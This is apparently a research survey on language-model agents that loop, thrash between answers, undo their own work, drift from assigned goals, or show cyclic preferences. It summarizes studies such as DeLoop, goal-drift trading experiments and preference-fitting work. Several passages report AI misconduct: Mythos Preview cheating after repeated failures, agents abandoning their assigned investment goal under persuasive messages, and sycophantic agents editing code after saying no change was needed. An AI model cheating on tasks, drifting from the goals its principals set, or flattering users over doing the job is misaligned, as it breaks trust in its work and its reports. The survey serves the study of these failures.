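Signs of distress can help developers find faulty training problems, and Anthropic sometimes used them this way with Mythos Preview. They are probably less useful for this in newer models. Anthropic estimates that broken or impossible tasks caused only about 1% of the distress in Mythos 5.1, and the rest arose on tasks that were hard or whose answers were hard to verify. Responses with many reversals were three to five times as likely as others to express distress. Anthropic's discussion of Mythos 5 says the root cause of such frustrated behavior in general remains uncertain.

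### Why Anthropic treats it as a welfare concern

Anthropic is unsure whether Claude has welfare, but looks for signs that something might be going badly for the model. Thrashing between two answers stood out because the model wrote as though it were distressed while internal features for negative emotions were active.

Anthropic averaged Mythos Preview's internal representations of emotion over 40 examples of thrashing. Those for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed, and returned to normal once it recovered. Those for "safe", "content" and "calm" fell and then came back up over the same period.

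These measurements show that the model represents negative emotions while it thrashes, but not that it feels them, since a model might also represent outrage while writing about an outraged character. The measurements also aren't fully independent of the transcripts, because the text the model is writing affects its internal activity. The panic feature is a partial exception, as it was often active when the text expressed no distress. Anthropic acknowledges that treating emotional text as a guide to welfare relies on the very uncertain assumptions that the text reflects the actual states of whatever might be having experiences, and that those states matter in roughly the way human ones do.

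Anthropic also asked Opus 4.6 about thrashing in interviews before the model's release. The model suggested that thrashing might be an unusually plausible source of bad experience. One instance said that something outside the model's reasoning was overriding its computation, and compared this to "knowing what's right, being unable to act on it". This argument is coherent and closely matches the habit explanation, but it is weak evidence about what thrashing is like, because the model was judging a description of the behavior rather than recalling an episode. Anthropic had also shown some of the interviewed instances a draft of the system card, and it calls such interviews an imperfect way to learn a model's views.

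When Mythos Preview repeatedly failed at a task, which can happen without a competing answer, Anthropic sometimes saw representations of desperation rise before the model cheated. Anthropic concludes that developers have a practical reason to address such states even if the model feels nothing.

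## Language-model agents that repeat and reverse their work on long tasks

Language-model agents often work on tasks that take dozens or hundreds of steps, such as repairing a program. At each step, the agent chooses an action, usually a call to a software tool, and reads the result. It may repeat actions, switch back and forth between them, or undo its own work.

This behavior has at least four possible causes: lost or unused memory, errors in what the model has learned, false beliefs, and competing or changing goals. Only the last involves a conflict between goals. (Some endless loops don't come from the model at all. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched 6,549 repositories of agent software and confirmed 68 cases, in 47 projects, where the program around the model set no effective limit on repeated steps.)

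### Repeating a step without learning anything

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was counting clusters of online servers on a grid. The agent searched for an unvisited server and got the coordinates 3,0. Later it ran the same search twice more, with the same result. The search could only return 3,0 until the agent marked that server as visited, which it eventually did.

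One loop detector compares each tool call with every earlier one in the run. It flags a call as a loop if the tool and inputs match those of an earlier call, ignoring spacing and input order, and the result is identical. A repeated call that returns something new isn't flagged, so an agent can keep checking a download as long as the percentage keeps changing.

This rule is deliberately strict. In the main experiment, agents also made many calls that nearly repeated earlier ones. But when agents could see their full history, these near-repeats were more common in tasks they solved than in tasks they failed. Trying small variations is often a sensible way to search. Oscillation in the narrow sense, where an agent tries one input, then another, then the first again within three calls, occurred in only about 3% of tasks.

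### Lost memory and unused memory

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so developers often have an agent replace the older part of its history with a summary. Chen and colleagues measured how this affects looping in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using CodeGym, a set of coding problems turned into interactive tasks. With its full history, the agent looped at least once in 29.0% of runs. This rose to 57.3% when it summarized its history after 4,096 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), and to 64.7% when it did so after 2,048.

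To test whether the missing records caused the agent to repeat calls, they took 300 histories that the agent had already summarized and made two versions of each, one with the record of its most recent completed call and result and one without. They sampled the agent's next action eight times from each version. The agent repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it.

As far as an agent without the record can tell, it has not taken the step yet and the step still looks useful, so it is not undecided between two options. The robot that forgot its last trip to the laundry was in the same position.

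Forgetting explains only part of the looping. Agents with summaries repeated a call that was still in their context, word for word, in 25.2% of runs, close to the 29.0% for agents with their full history. Summarizing therefore seems to add loops to an existing tendency. Listing the agent's past actions in the summaries did not help much, as agents still looped in 52.0% to 62.7% of runs.

The form of the record made little difference to how often the agent repeated an action. At 150 points where the agent had looped, it repeated the action 15.3% of the time when it could see the original record, 17.6% when it saw a one-line statement of what it had done, and 43.3% when it saw neither. The time since the action mattered more. In another set of 150 loops, the agent repeated a call 4.9% of the time immediately after making it, but 16.5% of the time at the later point where it had looped, although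 the record was still there.

Summarizing an agent's history affects looping more in some models than in others. On tasks long enough to need a summary, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 33.1% of runs with its full history and 61.9% with summaries. Llama-3.1-8B looped in about 44% of runs either way.

Averaged over six models, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. This doesn't show that loops cause failure, because a hard task could cause both. A better test is to remove the loops and see whether the agent solves more tasks.

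### Training an agent on its own loops

Chen and colleagues built a training method, also called DeLoop, that gets its examples from the agent's own runs:

1. Run the agent on training tasks and find each looping action.
2. Find the first later action in the same run that differs from it and is not itself a loop. In the server example, this is marking the server as visited.
3. Pair the two actions with the history the agent saw just before it looped.
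4. Train the model to favor the later action over the looping one, given that history.

The last step uses direct preference optimization, which makes one response more likely relative to another than it was in the original model. The system doesn't need labels showing which runs succeeded or what the right action was.

| Model, using summaries | Runs with a loop, before and after training | Tasks solved, before and after training |
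|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% → 12.3% | 45.1% → 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% → 2.0% | 17.8% → 19.4% |

The 8B model nearly stopped looping but solved hardly any more tasks, so its loops were probably more a symptom of its failures than a cause. The two larger models each gained about seven percentage points, so looping seems to have taken up steps they could have used productively.

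Training mostly taught the 8B model to avoid repeats. At 250 points where an untrained agent had looped, training cut the share of repeats from 15.6% to 6.0%. The trained model was no more likely to take the action that had ended the loop (19.2%, down from 20.8%), but it was much more likely to submit a final answer (24.0%, up from 3.6%).

An agent can easily avoid repeating itself by giving up early. Chen and colleagues prove a simple version of this. Suppose an agent's history has been reduced to a summary and, given what the agent can still see, any action it takes has at least a probability δ of being a repeat. If the agent averages at most ε repeats per task, it can average at most ε/δ actions per task. For example, if δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.5, it can average at most five actions. To repeat itself less without taking fewer actions, an agent has to get better at telling repeats from new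 actions.

The trained 8B model took 4.67 steps per task, down from 15.00, and also looped less often than the untrained model at the same point in a run. On the 164 tasks where the trained model answered within four steps on average, both models were right in 30.1% of runs. The untrained model averaged 13.0 steps on those tasks, so its extra steps did not improve its accuracy. In two other environments, where the 8B model rarely succeeded even before training, a version of the training cut looping from 73.7% to 40.9% and from 96.5% to 83.5%, but success also fell by one or two percentage points.

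Chen and colleagues also tried an external program that blocked repeated calls and returned the earlier result with a warning. The agent still proposed a repeat in 71.3% of tasks, about the same as without the program (69.8%), whereas DeLoop cut this to 13.6%. Both methods would appear to have fixed the agent if one looked only at the calls that ran.

### Why an easy step can beat a hard one

A model can also loop while reasoning, even when it uses no tools and everything it has written is still in its context. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model that was solving a problem about pairs of letters. The model correctly counted the pairings, then stated over and over that each word consists of its two letters in alphabetical order, and never got any further.

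Their explanation starts with how a model behaves when it can't distinguish between several possible next steps. Suppose the reasoning in its training data takes the correct next step 70% of the time and returns to the beginning the other 30%. The correct step is one of five candidates and varies by problem, and the model can't identify which one fits.

The model learns to predict its training examples, and since it can't distinguish the five candidates, its best prediction divides the 70% equally among them, giving each a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14. Going back is always the same easy step, so it keeps its full 0.3. If the model always takes the most probable single step, it goes back, even though the five candidates together are more probable. When it reaches the same point again, the probabilities are the same, so it goes back again.

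If the easy step has probability p and the model cannot distinguish between n hard steps, each hard step has probability (1 − p)/n. The model picks the easy step whenever p is larger than that. With p = 0.3 and three hard steps, each hard step has a probability of about 0.23, so the model picks the easy one. With only two hard steps, each has a probability of 0.35, so the model picks one of them and moves forward.

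Pipis and colleagues trained small models on simple mazes. In each maze, a path led from the start to a junction with five corridors, one of which ended at the goal. In the training examples, each step went toward the goal with probability 0.7 and otherwise returned to the start. When a trained model always took its most probable step, it tended to shuttle between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in about 5% of tests, compared with the 20% expected from picking a corridor at random. When the corridors were shorter, the models learned to choose the right one and hardly looped.

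These models have only one goal and assign 70% of their probability to making progress. But they have learned the wrong probabilities for the individual steps, so they stall when they take the most probable step.

### How often reasoning models loop

Pipis and colleagues also tested open reasoning models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students. They counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. When they loosened the rule to 10 tokens repeated 10 times, nearly all the extra responses they checked were false alarms, such as those in which the model had good reason to reuse a formula.

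The rates below are for models that always choose the most probable next token.

| Model | Responses that loop |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled Qwen 32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3 1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, which produced the reasoning that OpenThinker3 trained on | 4% |

Within each family, larger models looped less. The comparison with QwQ-32B is the most informative, because the OpenThinker3 models were trained to imitate its written reasoning. If they had imitated it perfectly, they would loop no more often than it does. Looping was also more common on harder problems. OpenThinker3 1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest.

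Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models were an exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then repeated that they were about to present it, so a high looping rate doesn't always mean that the problem was too hard for the model.

In the letter-pairs case, Pipis and colleagues cut off the small model's response just before its final loop and had each model continue from there 50 times, with some randomness. Another language model judged that 34 of QwQ-32B's continuations contained a useful insight, compared with 1 of the small model's. This fits the explanation, but the test covers only one problem, and in real reasoning it is hard to list every possible next step and measure its probability.

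### What randomness can fix

Developers usually reduce loops by raising the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token. Pipis and colleagues found that all the reasoning models they tested looped at low temperatures and looped less as the temperature rose.

But a higher temperature doesn't change the learned probabilities. In a version of the maze task whose training examples sometimes explored wrong corridors, a model at a temperature of 1 took 67.4 steps on average, 2.74 times as many as a perfect learner. It reached the goal in about 72% of tests, while a perfect learner would almost always reach it in the same number of steps. The small OpenThinker3 models also stopped looping at higher temperatures but still wrote much longer answers than QwQ-32B.

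Randomness works better when the errors are small. In another maze task, the training examples chose among five corridors with equal probability and went back to the start after each dead end. The trained models came close to equal probabilities, but tended to give slightly higher probabilities to the same one or two corridors each time they returned to the junction. When the models always took the most probable step, they visited the most likely corridor about 12 times on average and reached the goal in 44% of tests. Adding a little randomness raised the success rate to about 99%.

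The model's second-ranked option also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits. The model never chose that option, so copying its own earlier choices does not explain that consistency. Training on examples that favored unvisited corridors fixed the problem without any randomness. The trained model never entered the same corridor twice and always reached the goal.

Copying can still make a loop harder to leave once it has begun. Pipis and colleagues added examples of endless looping to the training data, one in every thousand. This had no noticeable effect early in a response, but once the model had gone back several times, its probability of going back again rose toward 1. Something similar may have happened when Claude Opus 4.6 kept writing 48.

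### Acting on a false note

An agent can also act on a false record of what it has done. In 2025, Anthropic had Claude play the video game Pokémon Red in public. The game produces far more history than the model can hold, so Claude kept written notes. At one point, it wrote that it had already crossed a cave it still needed to cross, so it tried to leave whenever it was inside.

Leaving the cave was reasonable given Claude's mistaken note that it had already crossed it. To a viewer, Claude would have looked like it was oscillating or undoing its own progress, but its goal didn't change and it used its memory as intended. A larger memory would only have preserved the mistake. Claude needed to check the note against the game, for example by asking whether it had ever reached the town on the other side.

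Later models got further. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished the nearly identical Pokémon Blue in May 2025, though it had more help from the software around it, so the two runs are not a fair comparison of the models. Google reported that Gemini could still take a very long time to undo false statements in its own summaries and goals.

Agents that share their work can make a similar mistake about its history. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) studies coding agents that take turns on the same program. The agents often mistook the previous agent's changes, which served a different requirement, for a failed attempt at their own task. An agent that makes this mistake has good reason to remove the changes.

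The study counts a "redo" when one agent adds at least three lines, the other removes them, and the first puts them back on its next turn. Letting the agents see who had changed what made it easier for them to restore their own earlier versions, so it was not a straightforward remedy. As with Rabinowicz's married couple, each agent's choices can be consistent while the shared program alternates between versions.

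### When an agent drifts from its goal

In the cases so far, the agent keeps one goal throughout. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep to their assigned goal when something pulls them toward another. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund. Its standing instructions were either to maximize profit or to minimize the emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both goals.

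In the first experiment, the agent received emails and news articles that favored the other goal but contained no direct instruction to change course. Arike and colleagues measured drift by comparing the share of its budget that the agent invested in the right stocks with and without these messages. If the share was 80% without them and 60% with them, the drift score was 0.2, out of a maximum of 1.

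When the instructions only stated the goal, all four models drifted. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to seek profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift.

Messages caused the most drift when they appealed to values that developers train models to have, which is some evidence of competing goals. The agent drifted more after an email explaining how seeking profit could help pension funds than after one bluntly demanding that it seek profit. It may have been weighing its assigned goal against a trained wish to be helpful, or it may have reasonably concluded that the people it worked for now wanted something different. More explicit instructions would reduce drift in either case.

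In the second experiment, the agent was to seek profit until the fund reached a certain size, then cut emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The longer the agents had spent seeking profit, the worse they were at switching. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of trading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds, though it sometimes failed to sell all its high-emission stocks.

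Every model failed to sell more often than it bought the wrong stocks. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost entirely low-emission stocks after the switch but kept more of its old holdings the longer the profit phase lasted. As a result, its purchases and holdings served different goals. The instructions in this experiment called for the agent to reverse its earlier work, so an observer who treated every reversal as a failure would have rated the drifting agents as more coherent than the obedient ones.

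### Why agents keep doing what they did before

Arike and colleagues considered three explanations for the poor switching, one of which was that the instructions were too far back in the text. To test this, they replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, and most of the drift disappeared.

Another possible explanation was that agents imitate their own past behavior. To test this, Arike and colleagues kept the messages the agents had received but replaced the agents' replies with nonsense. The more nonsense replies there were, the worse the agents performed afterward, and the models that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to get worse the most. Most of these correlations were not statistically significant, so they call the evidence suggestive.

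The third was that some models are better at reminding themselves of their goal. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a run that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had started, and Claude drifted more when it continued one that GPT-4o mini had started. But the differences between the two models remained large.

If imitation is the main cause, the agent may not have two goals. It may keep profitable stocks because the text in its context shows an agent keeping them. An agent that had come to value profit should also pursue it in new ways, such as by buying profitable stocks it had never owned. Haiku's behavior fits imitation or inertia better, since it bought stocks that served the new goal and left its old holdings alone. GPT-4o mini's behavior is less clear, because in most runs where it also faced pressure to seek profit, it stated a goal closer to profit than to cutting emissions.

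### Inheriting another agent's drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of them scored close to zero for drift over 30 rounds of pressure.

Each model then took over from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted for 30 rounds. The assigned goal was still to maximize profit. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. Models that reasoned before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. Testing each model only from the start of a task can therefore miss a weakness that appears when one agent takes over another's work.

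Models again left the switch half finished in a harder version. GPT-4o mini had cut emissions for 32 rounds as a temporary goal, then continued for 10 more after it should have switched to profit. Newer models then took over. Most recognized that the goal was now profit and put new money into profitable stocks, but they kept the environmental stocks they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within 10 rounds.

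Unclear instructions may account for part of this. Under a weaker version of the instructions, agents often stated the right goal but still had a drift score above zero. With explicit instructions that the whole budget included stocks the fund already held, GPT-5-mini followed the goal perfectly. The other models improved only slightly or not at all.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether agents drift because they give too little weight to their standing instructions. They had a user directly contradict those instructions, with no other pressure. Qwen3-235B usually stuck to its instructions, though it was one of the models that drifted most after a takeover. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually obeyed the user, though it could switch goals reliably in another test. An agent's response to an open conflict is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will drift.

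The results also depend on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, most models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini. Menon and colleagues think this may be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but the models may also be more inclined to pursue one of the competing goals than the other.

### When a user works against the task

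Coding agents face a more direct conflict when a user changes the program they are repairing. *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in this situation. When an agent reached the part of the program it needed to fix, a simulated user made a small, plausible edit that was incompatible with the repair and sent a message about the edit. The user could try this up to three times per task.

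Tan and colleagues checked the edits by running tests on the program. An edit was usable only if the program failed the tests with that edit alone and still failed when they added a known correct repair. The agent therefore had to remove or rewrite the user's code to succeed, because adding its repair to that code would not be enough.

On 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software problems, edits that conflicted with the agent's repair reduced the share of tasks solved by an average of 7.7 percentage points. The loss was 1.3 points for GPT 5.5, 1.8 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B. Edits that did not conflict with the repair had almost no effect (an average of 0.1 points across seven models), so the interruption itself did not cause the losses.

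Tan and colleagues examined the runs that failed on tasks the same model had solved when working alone. In 63.3% of them, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. The agent may never have noticed the conflict, or it may have deferred to the user, which would be a conflict between obeying the person and completing the task.

A further experiment with four of the models helps to separate these explanations. Sending the messages without editing the code had little effect. Making the edits silently reduced success for every model, by 1.0 to 9.5 points. MiniMax M2.7 had the largest drop, 9.5 points with silent edits and 12.0 with both edits and messages. Most of its drop therefore occurred even when nobody told it that the user had made the change, which suggests that failing to notice the conflict matters more than deference.

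Agents often removed the user's code and still failed. In a smaller sample, GPT 5.5 acted against the user's last edit in 90% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 each did so in 80%. But across models, 28% of the runs in which the agent acted against the edit still failed. When Claude Opus 4.8 failed, it had more often replaced the user's code with something wrong than left it in place.

If the user makes the same edit three times and the agent removes it each time, the program's history will look like oscillation. But the agent is pursuing one goal consistently, and each removal responds to the user's latest edit. An observer has to know who made each change before calling the history self-undoing.

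### How often coding agents undo their own edits

Researchers have measured how often coding agents undo their own work, but only in a setting that strongly encourages it. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user ask agents ten times in a row to refactor 60 small Java programs that were already clean. Refactoring means improving how code is organized without changing what it does. The simulated user never said what to change or why. Most of the measurable improvement came in the first round.

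The agents left the program unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 rounds. The table shows results for the 50 programs that implemented standard algorithms. Its middle column shows the number of classes, methods and similar parts that the agent added and later removed.

| Model | Parts added and later removed, per program | Rounds with an edit, among those where the agent said no more changes were needed |
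|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.5 | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4 | 36.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7 | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.8 | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.0 | 16.0% |

The opposite pattern, in which an agent deleted something and later restored it, was much rarer. It happened about 1.3 times per program for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.02 times for the two Claude models.

Both columns of the table probably overstate the problem. The first column's formula identifies each part by its name and inputs, so renaming a method that the agent had added would count as removing it. The second column depends on a search for phrases such as "already well-refactored", which an agent could truthfully write after making a useful edit.

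Jiang and colleagues attribute the constant editing to sycophancy, the tendency to please a user at the expense of doing the job well. On this view, the agent has goals of satisfying the user and keeping the code clean, and each new request makes it favor another edit. This is plausible, especially for the agents that said no change was needed and made one anyway. But a single goal could also explain the reversals. If the agent's only goal is to do what the user asks, and many ways of organizing the code are about equally good, it will switch between them and sometimes return to an earlier one. A repeated request is also weak evidence that the user disliked the last version, so these reversals don't perfectly fit the definition of self-undoing.

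In repeated runs on one program, GPT-5.5 reversed more of its own work when it used more reasoning effort. More specific requests, in the style of an experienced developer, also led to more reversals. Jiang and colleagues suggest rewarding agents for stopping at the right time and checking whether each edit changes the program's behavior or improves its quality.

Measuring reversals in ordinary work is harder because agents can undo an edit in several ways. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) tracks an editor's undo command, commands that restore a single file, and commands that reset every file the agent has edited. It excludes commands that set changes aside and bring them back, because these almost always come in pairs and leave the program as it was. Counting every command that removes code would make these agents look much less stable than they are.

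Going back can also be the right decision, and agents may do it too rarely. *TraceML* (2026) follows agents that develop machine-learning systems over many hours. When their results got worse, the agents recovered at least as often as people did, and OpenAI's Codex recovered from 89% of its setbacks. But they almost never returned to an earlier approach after trying a different one. Penalizing agents for reversing their work could make them even less likely to abandon an approach that isn't working.

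## Language models whose choices form cycles

A coding agent's reversals are hard to interpret because so much changes from one step to the next. Researchers can test for conflicting preferences more directly by asking a language model to choose between two options at a time. If it picks A over B, B over C and C over A, its choices form a cycle, like those of the trader who paid to return to where it started.

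### Fitting one ranking to noisy choices

*Utility Engineering* asked 23 models which of two briefly described states of the world they would prefer. One option might be receiving a kayak and the other a 10% fall in global poverty. The model had to reply with "A" or "B". Because a model's answer can vary, the researchers usually asked each question ten times, and also swapped the order of the options. They then combined the answers into a win rate for each pair.

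To turn win rates into a ranking, they fitted a Thurstonian model. It treats the chooser as having a slightly different utility for an option each time the question comes up. The utility of option x varies around an average μ(x) with a variance of σ²(x), and the chooser picks whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. The probability that x beats y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

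where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, x wins about 84% of the time.

Under this model, the option with the higher average always wins more than half the time, so the underlying win rates can't form a cycle. Any cycle in the data must be due to chance, because each question is asked a limited number of times. A chooser that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles.

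In the largest models, the chance of a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes was below 1%. Larger models were also more decisive, and a single set of utilities predicted their choices better. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the utility fit on seven newer models and predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing.

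These accuracy scores measure only which option in each pair wins more often. A 55–45 split counts the same as a 95–5 split, so a high score doesn't show that one noisy ranking explains the win rates.

The LessWrong post *Do LLMs have desires* questions whether such choices reveal goals at all. It argues that people show what they want by working for it, and that a choice between two descriptions gives a model no chance to do so. Naming a painting to save doesn't fully answer this objection, because it takes no effort either.

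### Wording and order

*Utility Engineering* checked whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini kept their rankings when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them or changed the labels. The rankings stayed very similar, and they also stayed similar when the question came after a long software log. But the log had nothing to do with the choices, so this doesn't show that a model would keep its ranking after a long conversation about the options. A ranking of hundreds of outcomes can also stay much the same overall while many close comparisons flip.

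The order of the options is a bigger problem. Suppose a model always picks whichever option comes first. Asked "A or B?", "B or C?" and "C or A?", it picks A, then B, then C. These choices form a cycle even though the model has no preference among the three.

When real models have no clear preference between two options, they tend to choose by position. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever order the options came in, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". *Utility Engineering* interprets this as a way of expressing indifference when the question forces a choice. Averaging over both orders gives each option a 50% win rate in these cases, and the utilities then fit the models' choices much better.

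The better fit is weaker evidence for indifference than it may seem. Averaging would also improve the fit if the model had a mild preference that its habit of answering "A" overrode, or a preferential gap. Slightly improving one option would help tell these cases apart, since an indifferent model should then pick it in both orders.

Position bias may also explain part of the trend toward coherence. Across 20 models, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found that more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 on a dataset from the question-and-answer site Quora. Excluding models with strong position biases weakened this to −0.60. On GDPval, a set of professional tasks, the correlation without those models was only −0.25 and not statistically significant. The paper emphasizes the results for all 20 models, on the grounds that a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is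 reasonable for measuring coherence, but cycles caused by a habit of picking the first option are not evidence of conflicting goals.

### A test for a single ranking

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether one ranking plus noise could explain the choices of seven open models. The models chose whom a runaway car should hit, and compared jokes by funniness, American cities by population, and radioactive isotopes by half-life. Each task had 50 items, or 1,225 pairs. The researchers used four versions of the instructions, showed each pair in both orders, and labeled the options with random letters.

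Chawla and colleagues' test uses the size of the win rates. Suppose A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. If these answers came from one ranking with equal noise on every item, A should beat C at least 80% of the time, because A is further ahead of C than of B. If A beats C only 60% of the time, the shortfall is 20 percentage points, even though there is no cycle. They averaged the shortfalls over all triples and compared this average with the one from simulated choices based on a single ranking.

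For every model and task, the observed shortfalls were too large, even when the researchers analyzed each wording and order separately. Some triples also formed cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

This is a stricter standard than the absence of cycles, and choices that fail it can still fit the model in *Utility Engineering*, which lets some options be noisier than others. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, but A's utility has a standard deviation of 10 and the others' only 0.3. Then A beats B 54% of the time, B beats C 99% of the time, and A beats C 58% of the time. These choices fail the test badly, though they come from a single ranking. However, if A beats B more often than not, and B does the same against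 C, the model requires A to beat C at least as often as the smaller of those two win rates (54% here). Win rates that break this rule by more than chance allows, as a clear cycle would, rule out this model as well.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) describes an even looser test. A model repeatedly chooses which of two moral principles is worse to violate, and it passes if some ranking of seven principles agrees with its choices at least half the time on every pair. A stricter version requires 90%. The example with win rates of 80%, 80% and 60% passes the first version but not the second.

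### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model has several rankings, each consistent, and picks one at random each time it answers. On this account, cycles appear when researchers add the answers together, as they do in the majority vote among three goals.

| Ranking in use | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
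| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Win rate if all three are equally likely | A wins 2/3 | B wins 2/3 | C wins 2/3 |

A single noisy ranking can't reproduce the last row. Each option wins equally often overall, so the best fit gives them equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair.

Whether a user could see a cycle depends on how often the model picks a ranking. If it picks one at the start of a conversation and keeps it, its answers will never form a cycle. If it picks again for each question, its three answers will form a cycle a third of the time, which is more often than if it answered by tossing a coin.

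Chawla and colleagues looked for such rankings by fitting a weighted mixture of up to five, allowing for some purely random answers. On pairs left out of the fit, the mixture generally predicted choices at least as well as a single ranking. The gains were largest for the runaway car and the half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and cities. The table shows the effective number of rankings, which is higher when the weight is spread more evenly.

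| Chooser | Runaway car | City populations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| People | 2.6 | not tested |

For the runaway car, the rankings may reflect competing values. The largest group of human choices (59%) protected children and pregnant women, while another 26% protected doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking, which resembled that of the largest human group. Gemma 3 12B's two main rankings matched neither human group.

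A cycle alone doesn't show that a model has conflicting goals, because conflicting beliefs can cause one. Several models also seemed to have more than one ranking of cities by population, which is a matter of fact, not values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in two rankings with a combined weight of 41% and forty-first in its main one; Denver's actual rank is nineteenth. The model seems to have conflicting beliefs about Denver's population, and correcting them would remove the conflict without changing its goals.

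The mixture also leaves some violations unexplained. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, including Gemma 4 31B's choices about the runaway car, the test rejected the idea that a single ranking explained the choices, but the mixture found only one. The cause could be unequal noise or noise that affects similar items together, which Chawla and colleagues say their method can't separate from multiple rankings. They also note that the rankings still need independent evidence, such as different lines of reasoning in the models' written working.

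Their findings are compatible with the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*, because the two studies tested different models and had them compare different things. They studied models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, while *Utility Engineering* reported a rate below 1% for the largest models.

### Choices about money

Models are more consistent when the options are simple. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The models' choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive. The models rejected investments that had both a lower expected return and a higher risk, and all of them were risk-averse. One likely reason is that each option has only two numbers, so a single rule for trading risk against return can rank them all.

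The strength of the preferences was less stable. Moving an investment to another position in the list and relabeling it could change how highly a model valued it. So could adding a third investment that was clearly worse than one of the others, which should have made no difference. For open models, Buchanan and Foster could read the scores behind each choice, so they could detect a shift even when the choice stayed the same. They conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable, and that these shifts change its choices only when two options are close in value.

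Language models look less consistent when asked for amounts of money instead of choices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) studied six models' numerical judgments of people's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much a person would pay. No single utility function came close to reproducing the answers. But the models were estimating other people's preferences, so the inconsistency may lie in the models' beliefs about those people.

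### How much money a cycle is worth

Counting cycles gives a trivial inconsistency the same weight as a costly one. Economists can measure the cost from what people buy at different prices.

Suppose a customer buys one apple and two pears when apples cost $1 and pears cost $2. The next week the prices swap, and she buys two apples and one pear. She spends $5 each time, although the other basket would have cost $4. Her first purchase therefore suggests that she prefers the first basket, and her second suggests the opposite.

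A trader who knew her plans could profit from this. In the first week, he sells her the first basket for $5 and buys the second for $4. The next week, he sells her the second for $5 and buys the first for $4. He has made $2 and has the same fruit he started with.

Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed the money pump index in 2011 to express this profit as a share of spending. As Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, sets it out, the index for one cycle is

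1 − (cost of buying the next basket in the cycle at each set of prices) / (amount actually spent).

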